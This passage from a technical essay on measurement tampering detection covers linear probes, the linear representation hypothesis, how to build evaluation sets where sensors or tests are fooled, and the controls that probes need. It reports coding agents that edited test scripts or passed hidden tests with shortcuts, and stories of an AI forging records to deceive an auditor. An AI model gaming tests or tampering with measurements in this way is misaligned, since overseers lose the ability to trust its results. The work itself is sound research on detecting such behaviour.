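and a linear probe with weights (1, 1, −2) recovers y exactly. The product adds no information, because anyone could compute it from m and e, but the linearly usable information rises from 0 to ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

Whether a linear probe can read the truth depends on which cases we include as well as which numbers the embedding holds. In the vault, tampering only makes readings positive, so "diamond safe, sensor wrong" never happens. In the three remaining situations y = m − e, so a linear probe can read the truth without any product. But in the trusted set e is always 0, so the data don't determine its weight. A regularised probe (one whose training penalises large weights) sets that weight to 0 and outputs m, which gives fake positives the same score as real ones. Transfer from the trusted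 set therefore fails even though y is linearly readable across all the vault's cases.

Real networks often have directions for exclusive-ors, an observation that *Compressed Computation* (2025) credits to Marks. The paper also discusses Marks's worry that a probe trained on data where one feature is always off can't distinguish the other feature from the exclusive-or of the two. In the paper's toy network, reading the exclusive-or takes weights about 2.4 times as large overall as reading the single feature, so regularisation favours the single feature. This preference helps a probe find y if the network encodes y directly, but it favours the measurement m if the network encodes m and e and computes y from them.

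### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers often justify using a linear probe by citing the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that used the term by December 2025, up from 16 at the end of 2023. They distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature has its own direction, from a weak version, that some features do.

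Evidence from language models contradicts the strong version. Several models place the days of the week and the months around a circle, and numbers in two-digit sums along a spiral. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, while finding abundant evidence that directions approximate some features well. The weak version can't be refuted, because its defenders can always say that a counterexample isn't one of the "some" features it covers. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to name one model, one place in it, one feature, one distribution of cases and a tolerated error. They also distinguish whether a linear encoding forms from whether the model uses it. One claim about formation that an experiment could refute is that a linear probe on the vault model's last embedding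 reaches a Real vs Fake AUROC of 0.9 on the untrusted set.

Recent work suggests that curved features are common. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) finds them for concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature. It also reports that moving activations along the curve changes the model's output smoothly, so the model seems to use the curve. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) reports that the dominant concepts are often roughly linear, while the geometry around them is nonlinear.

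A linear probe can sometimes read a yes-or-no fact from a curved representation. If the seven days lie in order around a circle, a straight line can separate Saturday and Sunday from the other days, so the probe can tell whether it is the weekend, but no straight line can separate Monday and Thursday from the rest. For the diamond, a linear probe works only if the safe cases lie together on one side, and they may not. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) cites studies suggesting that truthfulness takes up several dimensions, in which case one direction might work for some kinds of case and fail for others.

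Even a feature that does have its own direction can be hard to read linearly. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, consider embeddings of the form h = Σ zⱼaⱼ, where zⱼ is the strength of feature j and aⱼ its direction. A probe with weights b returns

$$b\cdot h=\sum_j z_j\,(b\cdot a_j),$$

so any other active feature whose direction is not at right angles to b disturbs the reading. Suppose at most k features are active at once. A nonlinear decoder can recover them all from a number of neurons that grows roughly in proportion to k, but linear probes need a number that grows roughly with k². These bounds concern reading every feature, so they don't imply that the diamond would be among the casualties.

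*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) provides stronger support for the hypothesis. It assumes that embeddings are sums of a few "atomic" directions drawn from a very large stock, and derives predictions about sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite embeddings as such sums. If the theory is right, a small autoencoder should find the most common atomic directions, and larger ones should find them again. In two large text-embedding models, about 70% of the features from autoencoders with about 4,000 features had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 features. This is evidence for stable linear features in general, but it doesn't show whether "the diamond is still in the vault" is one of them.

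The model might be less likely to represent the diamond's fate linearly when the method of tampering is new, because new methods are rare almost by definition. Lee and colleagues describe a study in which linear relations appeared for pairs that often occur together in training text, such as countries and capitals, but not for rare pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. That result may not apply here, though, because those relations were facts that the models recalled, while the vault model has to work out the diamond's fate from the program it is given.

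### What would refute each claim

To catch fake positives, a developer needs linear readability on the untrusted set. Because labels exist only for easy cases, the developer also needs transfer from the trusted set. Dominance would help mainly by making the truth direction easier to find without labels. If the model uses the encoding to make its predictions, that would give some reason to expect the encoding to persist on new cases, at least where the predictions still depend on it.

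| Claim | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Presence | Two inputs with the same embedding but different values of y |
| Linear readability | A linear probe trained on plenty of true labels from the untrusted set stays near a Real vs Fake AUROC of 0.5 on held-out cases |
| Transfer | A probe that works where it was fitted fails, without refitting, under the changed conditions |
| Dominance | A regression that predicts the embedding from y explains little of the embedding's variance |
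| Use | Changing the encoding of y inside the network leaves the predicted measurements unchanged in cases where a change in y should alter them |

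## Build test cases where the measurements are wrong

Only cases where the sensors are wrong can distinguish a probe that detects whether the diamond is there from one that detects what the sensors show. A test needs many of these cases, and someone has to know the truth about each one.

### Why ordinary accuracy misleads

Each version of the vault's training data has 20,000 untrusted programs. The table shows their mix and the score of a rule that reports a diamond whenever all three measurements are positive.

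| Kind of program | Share | Diamond there? | Is the rule right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real positive | 40% | Yes | Yes |
| Fake positive | 10% | No | No |
| All measurements negative | 35% | No | Yes |
| Mixed measurements | 15% | No | Yes |

The rule uses only the measurements, yet it is right about 90% of the time. Its ordinary AUROC over all the cases also looks good, at 0.92, because it scores a real positive above five-sixths of the programs without a diamond and ties it with the rest. But its Real vs Fake AUROC is only 0.5.

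A probe that catches half of the fake positives but wrongly rejects one in eight real positives is also 90% accurate, because each kind of error affects 5% of the cases. Its Real vs Fake AUROC, however, is 0.69. Accuracy also depends on the share of programs that are fake positives. If that share were only 2%, the rule would be right 98% of the time without having improved.

### The four datasets from 2023

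The vault is one of four datasets that Roger and colleagues built.

| Dataset | Training cases | Fake positives in training | Fake positives in evaluation | Source of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 25,000 in each of 8 versions | 10% of untrusted cases | 40% | Running the program |
| Generated stories | 3,825 | 13% | 13% | GPT-4's answer |
| Text properties | 5,313 | 2% | 21% | GPT-4's answer |
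| Function correctness | 113,560 | 5% of untrusted cases | 40% | Reference solutions and deliberately faulty functions |

For the vault, the researchers wrote 105 action templates by hand, 29 easy and 76 hard, and a generator fills these in and combines them into programs. The labels are exact, but the programs are artificial, so a method may succeed by exploiting patterns that realistic data would not have.

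The stories are closer to judging an AI system's plans. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, wrote them about an AI that has to earn a set profit by a deadline. In one, the AI plans to patent inventions in quantum computing and renewable energy. In another, it plans to create a fake bank website, forge transaction records and use synthetic voices to answer the auditor's calls. Each story stops before the AI acts. GPT-4 then predicts what an auditor would find on the bank's website, in a call to the bank and in the transaction records. These predictions are the three measurements. GPT-4 also answers whether the money would really be in the account, and that answer is y. The "ground truth" is therefore GPT-4's opinion about an unfinished story, and a probe with a perfect score would have recovered that opinion.

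In the text properties dataset, the input is a passage of text with a list of conditions, and each condition that holds triggers a change to the passage. The last condition triggers three changes, which add expressions of joy, confident predictions and a disguised reference to a film. GPT-4 judges whether this condition holds, and its answer is y. A language model also rewrites the passage according to the list, and the measurements are GPT-4's checks of the result for positive emotions, predictions and film references. In one fake positive, the passage comes from a patent for an engine part and the last condition ("an example") fails. But the passage meets three other conditions because it is technical, scientific and about a niche topic, and these add happy anticipation, a discussion of prediction markets and a reference to an action film. Roger and colleagues themselves describe the dataset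 as very artificial and convoluted.

In the function correctness task, the input is a programming problem, five to ten tests and a function, and the measurements are the test results. Some functions are published solutions. For problems that an AI wrote, GPT-4's solutions count as correct, with an estimated error rate below 5%. Other functions come from AI models that tried to write code that passes only some of the tests, for example by mishandling an edge case. The task resembles real code review, except that the input includes the tests. Roger and colleagues call this very unrealistic.

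Another problem with the last two datasets is that the pure prediction models predict their measurements less accurately. The AUROCs are between 0.75 and 0.84 for text properties and function correctness, compared with above 0.9 for the vault and the stories. If a probe fails on one of the weaker models, it may be because the model never learned to predict the measurements well, and we would then learn little from the failure about what accurate predictors represent.

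These two datasets also lack traces of failed tampering. In the vault, measurements that disagree are strong evidence that someone interfered. A function with an ordinary bug also passes some tests and fails others, so disagreement between tests is much weaker evidence of tampering. This matters most for methods that try to find the truth without labels, since some of them learn from failed tampering, which a probe trained on true labels doesn't need.

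### Get the true labels by a separate route

True labels are useful only if they are right where the measurements are wrong. The stories are weak in this respect because GPT-4 supplies both the labels and the measurements. If GPT-4 mistakes a hopeless plan for a profitable one, it will probably answer yes to all four questions, and the case will count as a real positive.

A second set of tests, the obvious separate check for code, can have the same gaps as the first. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems and held back a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. In three cases, Anthropic's Claude Code passed both the visible and the hidden tests with a shortcut that did not solve the problem in general. The full set of tests covered the possible inputs poorly, so the hidden tests, drawn from it at random, did too.

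Tests aimed at likely mistakes catch more errors. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) retested 11,041 patches that coding agents had written for SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. All of the patches had passed the official tests. The researchers had a language model write plausible but faulty patches, then write tests to catch them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches. For one issue, the official test had tried only a text password, so 25 patches that did not convert other kinds of password to text had passed.

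The number of fake positives found depends heavily on how thorough the tests are. On the same 11,041 patches, tests from the earlier project *UTBoost* (2025) rejected only 105. (*UTBoost* reports much higher shares, 170 of 599 patches on one version of the benchmark and 92 of 584 on another, but only for tasks whose tests it had already found too weak.) Some of the 8,857 patches that passed the strengthened tests are therefore probably wrong too.

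Stronger tests can also reject good code. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 where their new tests required details of the reference solution. They then corrected those tests. Sometimes the right behaviour is unclear. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which people examined 77 patches that behaved differently from the reference solution. They judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be right, and were uncertain about the other 51. Leaving such cases out of a test set is reasonable, but the remaining cases are easier than the ones a developer would meet, so the number left out should be reported with the score.

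Test cases can also come from outside code, such as from mathematics, where human experts can label proofs. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs by language models, which 13 judges with experience of olympiad mathematics marked as correct or incorrect. One part, on 112 problems, includes only solutions with the right final answer. If we treat the final answer as the measurement and the validity of the proof as y, every case in this part is either a real positive or a fake positive.

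Two judges marked about 10% of the proofs independently and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge errs with probability p, independently of the other, then

$$0.904=(1-p)^2+p^2,$$

which gives p of about 5%. The true rate may be higher, because two judges who overlook the same subtle gap will agree.

We can work out what such errors do to a probe's score. Let α be the share of supposed real positives that are actually fake, and β the share of supposed fake positives that are actually real. If the mislabelled cases are otherwise typical of the group they truly belong to, a probe with a true AUROC of A appears to have

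$$A_{\text{observed}}=\tfrac12+(1-\alpha-\beta)\left(A-\tfrac12\right).$$

If 5% of the labels in each group are wrong, a perfect probe scores 0.95, so random errors make a good probe look somewhat worse. Errors that the labels share with the measurements are more dangerous, because they can give the wrong probe a higher score. In the stories, a probe that reproduced GPT-4's misreadings would score higher than one that judged the plans correctly.

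### Keep the labels out of the predictor's training

If the predictor is trained on the true labels, a truth direction in its embeddings might exist only because of that training. The labels can therefore be used to train a probe but not the predictor, and the probe must be scored on cases it wasn't trained on.

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) follows a similar rule on a much larger scale. The researchers released 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model, at competitive programming problems. The model writes code, sees the test results and can revise its work, and in one version of the task it can also edit the tests. Twelve hidden tests per problem and the verdict of a second language model supply the labels, and the detectors receive neither. The researchers split the data by problem, with 375 for training and 315 others for testing. If attempts at the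 same problem appeared in both sets, a probe could score well by remembering which problems the model tends to cheat on.

Jiang and colleagues probe the model that wrote the code, and that model is not a pure prediction model. To use their data to study the question about measurements, someone would have to train another model to predict the visible test results and then probe that model.

A test also stops being independent evidence once it has been used to write the code. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which two language models repaired software with the help of generated tests. Of the initial patches that passed those tests, 21.8% from one model and 33.0% from the other failed a withheld evaluation. After the models revised their patches using the test results, those shares rose to 25.5% and 35.9%.

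Pretraining is harder to control. A language model may have read the official solution to a public problem and could then recognise correct code from memory. Newly written problems reduce this risk, though they can still have weak tests.

### Separate the truth from tampering

In the vault's evaluation set, a missing diamond and successful tampering always occur together. Roger and colleagues left out every program where the diamond is safe but at least one measurement would have been positive without it. In the earlier notation, where mᵢ = y OR tᵢ, the remaining real positives all have t = (0, 0, 0), while the fake positives have t = (1, 1, 1). A probe that reads any one of the tᵢ therefore gets a perfect Real vs Fake AUROC, even if the embedding doesn't represent the diamond.

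Roger and colleagues omitted these programs from the evaluation set because they wanted to remove an AI system's incentive to tamper, and a tampering detector can do that as well as a diamond detector. But a high score on this set is weak evidence that the embedding represents y. A better evaluation set would include the omitted programs, which are already in the training data.

Code that passes its visible tests shows which combinations a test set needs:

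| | Code is right | Code is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No cheating | Ordinary success | Ordinary bug that the tests miss |
| Cheating | Unnecessary cheating | Successful cheating |

A probe for the truth has to distinguish between the two columns within each row. If the test set contains only ordinary successes and successful cheating, a probe for cheating will score just as well as a probe for the truth.

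The newer datasets contain examples of the other two combinations. In Gabor and colleagues' experiments, Google's Gemini once modified the test script even though its solution passed the original script. Jiang and colleagues found 150 attempts in which Qwen3-8B took a shortcut but the code still passed the hidden tests. Ordinary bugs are much more common. Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the patches that their strengthened tests rejected and found 47 with faulty logic and 35 that were incomplete fixes.

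Labels for cheating therefore can't replace labels for correctness. *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones is not by itself evidence of cheating. In one of its settings, *SimHack* (2026) counts code as a hack only if it passes every example in the prompt and fails every hidden test beyond them. It puts partly correct programs that happen to pass the examples in a separate class. This separation is sensible for studying cheating, but y is 0 for both classes.

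### Match real and fake cases on other features

A probe can also separate the two groups by a feature unrelated to the truth. In function correctness, many of the correct functions are reference solutions, while many of the wrong ones come from models that were trying to fail, so a probe might learn to recognise the style of each source. In the version of Jiang and colleagues' task with editable tests, 98.2% of the attempts labelled as cheating changed the tests, so a detector hardly needs the code.

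Comparing attempts at the same problem removes some of these cues. Jiang and colleagues calculate a separate AUROC for each problem that has both honest and cheating attempts (239 of their 315 test problems) and average the results. The same method would work with correct and incorrect code. It stops a probe from scoring higher by recognising hard problems, although differences in style between attempts at the same problem remain.

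Roger and colleagues tried to match the stories by subject. In many of the untrusted stories, the AI really earns the money, but by hacking, identity theft or forgery, so words associated with deception don't reveal whether the AI fooled the auditor. In other stories, outsiders try to make a successful AI look like a failure. When the researchers made an easier version without these complications, two of their detection methods solved it almost completely.

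### Keep some kinds of tampering unseen

People will want to use a probe on kinds of tampering that nobody has thought of yet, so some kinds should appear only in the evaluation. For each of the vault's eight versions, Roger and colleagues removed a random quarter of the hard templates from the training data and also tested their methods on programs built from those templates.

Removing templates at random may be too easy a test. Several templates can use the same idea, such as replacing one of Python's built-in functions, and some of these will usually remain in the training data. Removing every template that uses the idea would come closer to testing on a new trick. For code, one could train on attempts that edit the tests and evaluate on attempts that memorise the expected answers.

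### Collect enough fake positives

Suppose there are n real and n fake positives, all independent, and the true AUROC is A. A standard approximation for the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(n-1)(Q_1+Q_2-2A^2)}{n^2}},\qquad Q_1=\frac{A}{2-A},\quad Q_2=\frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

Q₁ approximates the chance that two random real positives both score above one random fake positive. Q₂ approximates the chance that one random real positive scores above two random fake ones. For A = 0.8, Q₁ is 0.667 and Q₂ is 0.711.

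| Cases in each group | Standard error | Approximate 95% range around 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.093 | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.045 | 0.71 to 0.89 |
| 200 | 0.022 | 0.76 to 0.84 |
| 800 | 0.011 | 0.78 to 0.82 |

With 200 examples in each group, a test can easily distinguish a probe that scores 0.8 from guessing, but not reliably from one that scores 0.83. The evaluation set for the stories has about 88 fake and 108 real positives, which gives a standard error of about 0.031. Gabor and colleagues had only 12 confirmed examples when they compared language models as judges of cheating, which they say was too few to rank the best models with confidence.

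If fake positives make up 10% of the cases, finding 200 of them by random sampling means labelling about 2,000 cases. At 2%, it means labelling about 10,000. This is why Roger and colleagues raised the share to 40% in two of their evaluation sets. As long as the added fake positives are typical, this does not bias the Real vs Fake AUROC, because that measure does not depend on how common each group is.

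The ratio of real to fake positives affects where to set an alarm. Suppose a threshold catches 80% of the fake positives and wrongly flags 10% of the real ones. In a balanced test set, 89% of the flagged cases are fake. That falls to 67% with four real positives for every fake one, as in the vault's training data, and to 44% with ten, as in the training data for text properties.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. If 200 programs all use the same trick, they are closer to one test of that trick than to 200 tests of tampering in general. Jiang and colleagues have 40,552 attempts at only 315 problems in their test data, so they estimate their uncertainty by resampling whole problems, keeping all attempts at each problem together. The equivalent for the vault would be to resample whole groups of related templates.

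## Train a probe on true labels and compare it with controls

Once a test set has enough labelled fake positives, a researcher can use a *ground-truth probe*, a linear probe trained on true labels, to measure how much of the truth a linear readout recovers. This shows whether methods that work without labels have anything to find. The probe can't serve as a safeguard, because a developer overseeing the hardest cases wouldn't have true labels to train it on.

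### The procedure

1. Train the model on measurements only, and confirm on new cases that it predicts them well.
2. Freeze the model's weights.
3. Choose which layer and position to probe, using labelled cases set aside for this choice.
4. Fit a linear probe to other labelled cases by choosing the w and b that minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{BCE}\big(s(w\cdot h_i+b),\,y_i\big)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

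where hᵢ is the embedding of case i, s turns a score into a probability, and λ sets the penalty on large weights.

5. Compute the Real vs Fake AUROC on cases that played no part in the earlier steps.

In step 1, a good overall score can hide poor performance on fake positives. Suppose a model always ranks real positives above negatives, but ranks fake positives against negatives at random. With four real positives for every fake one, as in the vault's training data, its AUROC for predicting the aggregated measurement is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90, although it has learned nothing about successful tampering. The fake positives therefore need their own measurement score.

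Step 3 needs separate data because the best of many layers can look good by luck. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes to detect correct answers to medical questions, then trained them again with shuffled labels, which leave nothing to learn. With shuffled labels, the average AUROC over all layers was 0.49. Picking the best layer each time raised the averages for the four styles of question to between 0.54 and 0.58, and one probe reached 0.62.

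The choice of training cases in step 4 also affects the result. A probe trained on every kind of vault program can lower its loss a lot by separating positives from negatives, but the Real vs Fake AUROC doesn't measure that separation. Training on positives alone, or on a set with many fake positives, makes the loss depend more on separating real positives from fake ones. Roger and colleagues used a set with 40% fake positives. Even so, their vault probe worked better at a learning rate 16 times their usual one, although its training loss was no lower. A good score on new cases proves that a linear readout exists, however the researcher found it, but a poor score may only mean that the fitting went badly.

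### A nonlinear probe and full fine-tuning

A low score can also mean that the embedding encodes the truth in a form that no weighted sum can recover, as in the exclusive-or example. A small nonlinear probe on the same embeddings helps check this.

A nonlinear probe often performs about as well as a linear one. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compared linear and nonlinear probes for false answers on 12 combinations of model and dataset, and their AUROCs never differed by more than 0.01. In the medical study, the nonlinear probe scored 0.037 higher on average. A nonlinear probe can also do worse, because it is harder to fit. On one small transformer in *Refit the Probe* (2026), it scored 0.525, while a linear probe scored 0.560.

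*Reasoning Theater* (2026) found a much larger gap. Its probes used activations from partway through the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a language model, to predict the model's final answer to a multiple-choice question. A linear probe was right 32% of the time, and an "attention probe", which learns how much weight to give each position in the text, was right 88% of the time. Some of that gap may come from reading many positions rather than from nonlinearity.

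Full fine-tuning trains all the model's weights on the true labels. Roger and colleagues report it alongside the linear probe but call it a loose upper bound, because the network might learn completely new representations during training. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) describe networks that had failed to learn to predict the next state of a simulated supernova explosion. A nonlinear probe on the frozen activations estimated the total internal energy with an average error of 126%. Fine-tuning the whole network cut this to 18%, although the result varied a lot between runs. Someone who saw only the fine-tuned score would have credited the original network with knowledge it probably lacked.

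If a linear probe fails on the vault and a nonlinear one succeeds, either the embedding represents the truth nonlinearly or the nonlinear probe has learned to compute it. If both fail and fine-tuning succeeds, a network of this kind can learn the task, but the frozen embedding probably doesn't hold the answer in an accessible form. If fine-tuning also fails, the model may be too weak or the labels too noisy, and we learn little about what accurate predictors represent.

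### What the 2023 experiments found

Roger and colleagues used the smallest pretrained model that predicted each dataset's measurements well enough. They plotted the ground-truth probe's scores but did not give the numbers, so the last column is based on their descriptions.

| Dataset | Model | AUROC, individual measurements | AUROC, aggregated measurement | Ground-truth probe, Real vs Fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
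| Diamond in a vault | CodeGen, 350 million parameters | 0.97 | 0.93 | High |
| Generated stories | Pythia, 1.4 billion | 0.92 | 0.91 | Nearly perfect |
| Text properties | MPT, 7 billion | 0.84 | 0.75 | Well above every label-free method |
| Function correctness | CodeGen, 2 billion | 0.77 | 0.80 | Low, but well above the simple baselines |

The paper's tables are inconsistent about how well the vault model predicts measurements. The main results list 0.97 for individual measurements and 0.93 for the aggregate, as above. An appendix lists 0.93 for individual measurements and 0.96 for the aggregate, so one table probably has its labels swapped. In a comment under the researchers' online post about the work, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, one of them explained that the "individual" figure is a single AUROC for all the sensors' pooled predictions, not an average of each sensor's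 AUROC. That doesn't settle which table is labelled correctly, but both figures are high.

The paper is also inconsistent about how far the vault's ground-truth probe outperformed the label-free methods. According to the text, none came close, but a summary table lists four that did. The best of these, a linear probe on the same embeddings, scored 0.93. A linear readout can therefore separate the vault's real and fake positives well. It is less clear whether the readout detects the diamond or the tampering, because the two always vary together in that evaluation set.

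On the stories, the probe almost perfectly recovered GPT-4's answers about whether the money would be in the account. This is the strongest of the four results, but it needs the controls described below. Although the researchers tried to match the subjects, a story about faking a bank's website may differ from one about patents in ways that even a crude text classifier could detect.

The low score on function correctness is weak evidence against linear representation, since that model was also poor at predicting the tests. The results from smaller models on the vault are more telling. Roger and colleagues repeated the experiment with three Pythia models, which had seen little code in pretraining:

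| Model | One measurement AUROC | The other |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, 350 million | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Pythia, 160 million | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Pythia, 70 million | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The Pythia models still predicted the measurements fairly well, but the paper says that their ground-truth probes were "much worse" than CodeGen's. The merging argument allows this gap between predicting measurements and representing the truth behind them. The evidence would be stronger if we knew how well the Pythia models predicted the readings of the fake positives. Some of their lost accuracy may come from those examples, in which case the probes failed partly because the models hadn't learned how tampering affects the readings.

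### The model before training, and random weights

A ground-truth probe may score well on the predictor's embedding because the model already represented the truth before it learned to predict measurements. The vault's predictor started as a code model, which may already have tracked the contents of lists. To check, one can fit the same kind of probe to the same layer and position of the original model. If both probes score 0.9, the predictor's probe may still catch fake positives, but the result doesn't support the idea that predicting measurements leads a model to represent the truth.

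A network with random weights is a stricter baseline because it has learned nothing. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) examined a network trained to generate promising drug molecules. A linear probe for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained copy. Training had clearly changed the network, since only the trained one could generate good molecules, but it barely changed the probe's score.

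A probe can score well on a random network because the network preserves much of its input. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for readable features in three language models and found average scores of 0.76 to 0.84. The same search on untrained copies gave 0.60 to 0.68, which the paper attributes to similarities between input words that survive the random layers.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper shows that a probe on the activations of a fully random network can predict better than chance whether a film review is positive. It recommends testing any finding against re-randomised networks. For the vault, one might fit the same kind of probe to 19 randomised copies of the model. The chance that the trained model would beat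 all 19 by luck is one in 20. Randomising a few layers at a time, or probing checkpoints saved during training, can also show where and when the truth becomes readable.

### Arbitrary labels

The probe may also learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the embedding. A common check is to shuffle the training labels, refit the probe and score it on the real labels. In the medical study, this reduced the AUROC from between 0.71 and 0.77 to an average of 0.49.

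That paper concludes that its probe was reading correctness and not some spurious feature, which doesn't follow. Shuffling breaks the link between the labels and every feature at once, so a vault probe that only detected tampering would also drop to 0.5. *Reasoning Theater* draws a different conclusion from a similar check, in which its attention probe fell to 28%, that the probe was reading out information and not computing anything extra. But no probe can learn the real answers from random labels, however much computing it can do. The check is still useful for showing what scores luck alone produces, including luck in choosing the layer. For continuous quantities, *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) reports each probe's error as a percentage of the error of a control trained on shuffled targets:

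$$\epsilon=100\times\frac{\text{mean absolute error of the probe}}{\text{mean absolute error of the control}}.$$

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a more informative control. They were probing ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. In their *control task*, each word in the vocabulary gets one random label, which it keeps wherever it appears, in training and in testing. A probe can then score well only by recognising words and memorising their labels. They defined

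$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

| Probe and embedding | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo's first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, ELMo's first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, ELMo's second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

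The nonlinear probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points on the real task and by more than 20 on the control task, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the embedding. ELMo's second layer beat the untrained network by only 0.3 points in accuracy, but by 10.8 in selectivity. Hewitt and Liang attribute this to probes on the untrained network relying more on recognising individual words. They compare a probe to a craftsperson, whose results depend on skill as well as materials, whereas Alain and Bengio had compared it to a thermometer.

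Pimentel and colleagues objected that control tasks are too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same label every time, so the best approach is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity seems to be misleading. Its method, which gets answers from a language model through a learned prompt, scored 74% on the control task. Selectivity would have ranked it worst of the methods compared, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper's explanation is that accuracy on random labels may not depend on the probe alone, since a good representation of words makes the labels easier to memorise.

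*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative that replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the embeddings. A probe that needs many examples or a complicated rule uses more bits, even if it is just as accurate. The paper reports that, unlike selectivity, this measure doesn't require careful tuning of the probe.

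A control task for the vault could use action templates in place of words, giving each template a random label. Each program would then take the label of its last action's template. If a probe learns those labels easily, it could also have memorised which templates tend to appear in fake positives.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying a hidden state out of a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, so that position still helps predict the label but nothing else about the state does. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in another.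 In the vault, one could shuffle the labels among positives that share a template. If the real probe scored 0.92 and the control 0.85, the templates would account for most of the probe's apparent success.

### Simple features of the input

A ground-truth probe may also rely on something obvious from the input. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) checks for this by training the same classifier on counts of three-to-five-character strings in the text, without the language model. For the vault, one could add the length of the program and the number of times it removes an item. If these features separate the real and fake positives as well as the embedding does, the probe's score is not evidence that the network has computed what happened to the diamond.

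Internò and colleagues report a case that passes this test. In their simulation of a red supergiant star, a linear readout of the raw physical fields estimated internal energy with an average error of 88%, while a linear probe on the best network's activations had an error of 18%. Internal energy was therefore much easier to read linearly from the network's activations than from its input.

### Why wide random features make almost anything readable

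The success of random networks has a mathematical explanation, which Kutluozen and colleagues use to argue that a good linear probe is weak evidence of a linear representation. Draw d random functions of the input, ψ₁ to ψ_d, and use their values as the embedding. Suppose that the target z is a weighted average over all the functions that could have been drawn, with weight β for each. A linear probe can compute the same average over the functions that were drawn:

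$$\hat z(x)=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d \beta_i\,\psi_i(x).$$

This works like an opinion poll, where a larger sample comes closer to the true average. If no function exceeds K in size and the average of β² is at most R², the expected squared error is at most K²R²/d. To get the error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is therefore enough to have

$$d\ \ge\ \frac{K^2R^2}{\epsilon\,\delta}.$$

Nothing in this embedding has learned about z. It only has to be wide.

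The required width depends on R. With K = 1 and both ε and δ set to 0.05, the formula gives 400R² functions, which is 400 if R is 1 and 40,000 if R is 10. R tends to be small for targets that vary smoothly with the input, and large for targets that flip when a small detail changes. The diamond's fate can flip when one line of the program changes, so the theorem gives little reason to expect it to be readable from a random embedding of ordinary width. Random weights are therefore a useful control for the vault, but the result has to be found by experiment.

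### The linear world model and its three diagnostics

Kutluozen and colleagues contrast this kind of embedding with a *linear world model*, in which the factors of interest account for most of what the embedding does. Let z be a list of k factors and let z̃ be the same factors rescaled to be uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. The embedding h is a linear world model of z, with residual level σ², if

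$$h(x)=A\tilde z(x)+\mu+\varepsilon(x),\qquad E[\varepsilon\tilde z^\top]=0,\qquad E\lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2\le\sigma^2\lVert A\rVert_F^2.$$

Here μ is a constant, ε is the part of the embedding that is not linear in the factors, and ‖A‖²_F is the variance that the factors contribute. If σ² is 0.25, the factors account for at least 80% of the total variance. This is the strong claim of dominance, applied to several factors at once.

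They propose three diagnostics. *Reverse predictivity* turns the usual probe around and predicts the embedding from the factors:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}}=1-\frac{\min_{B,c}E\lVert h-Bz-c\rVert^2}{E\lVert h-E[h]\rVert^2}.$$

It has a ceiling. If the factors vary in r independent ways, their linear image has at most r dimensions, so it can't capture more variance than the embedding's r largest principal components (the directions in which it varies most). With λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … as the variances along those components,

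$$R^2_{\text{rev}}\le C_r=\frac{\sum_{i\le r}\lambda_i}{\sum_i\lambda_i}.$$

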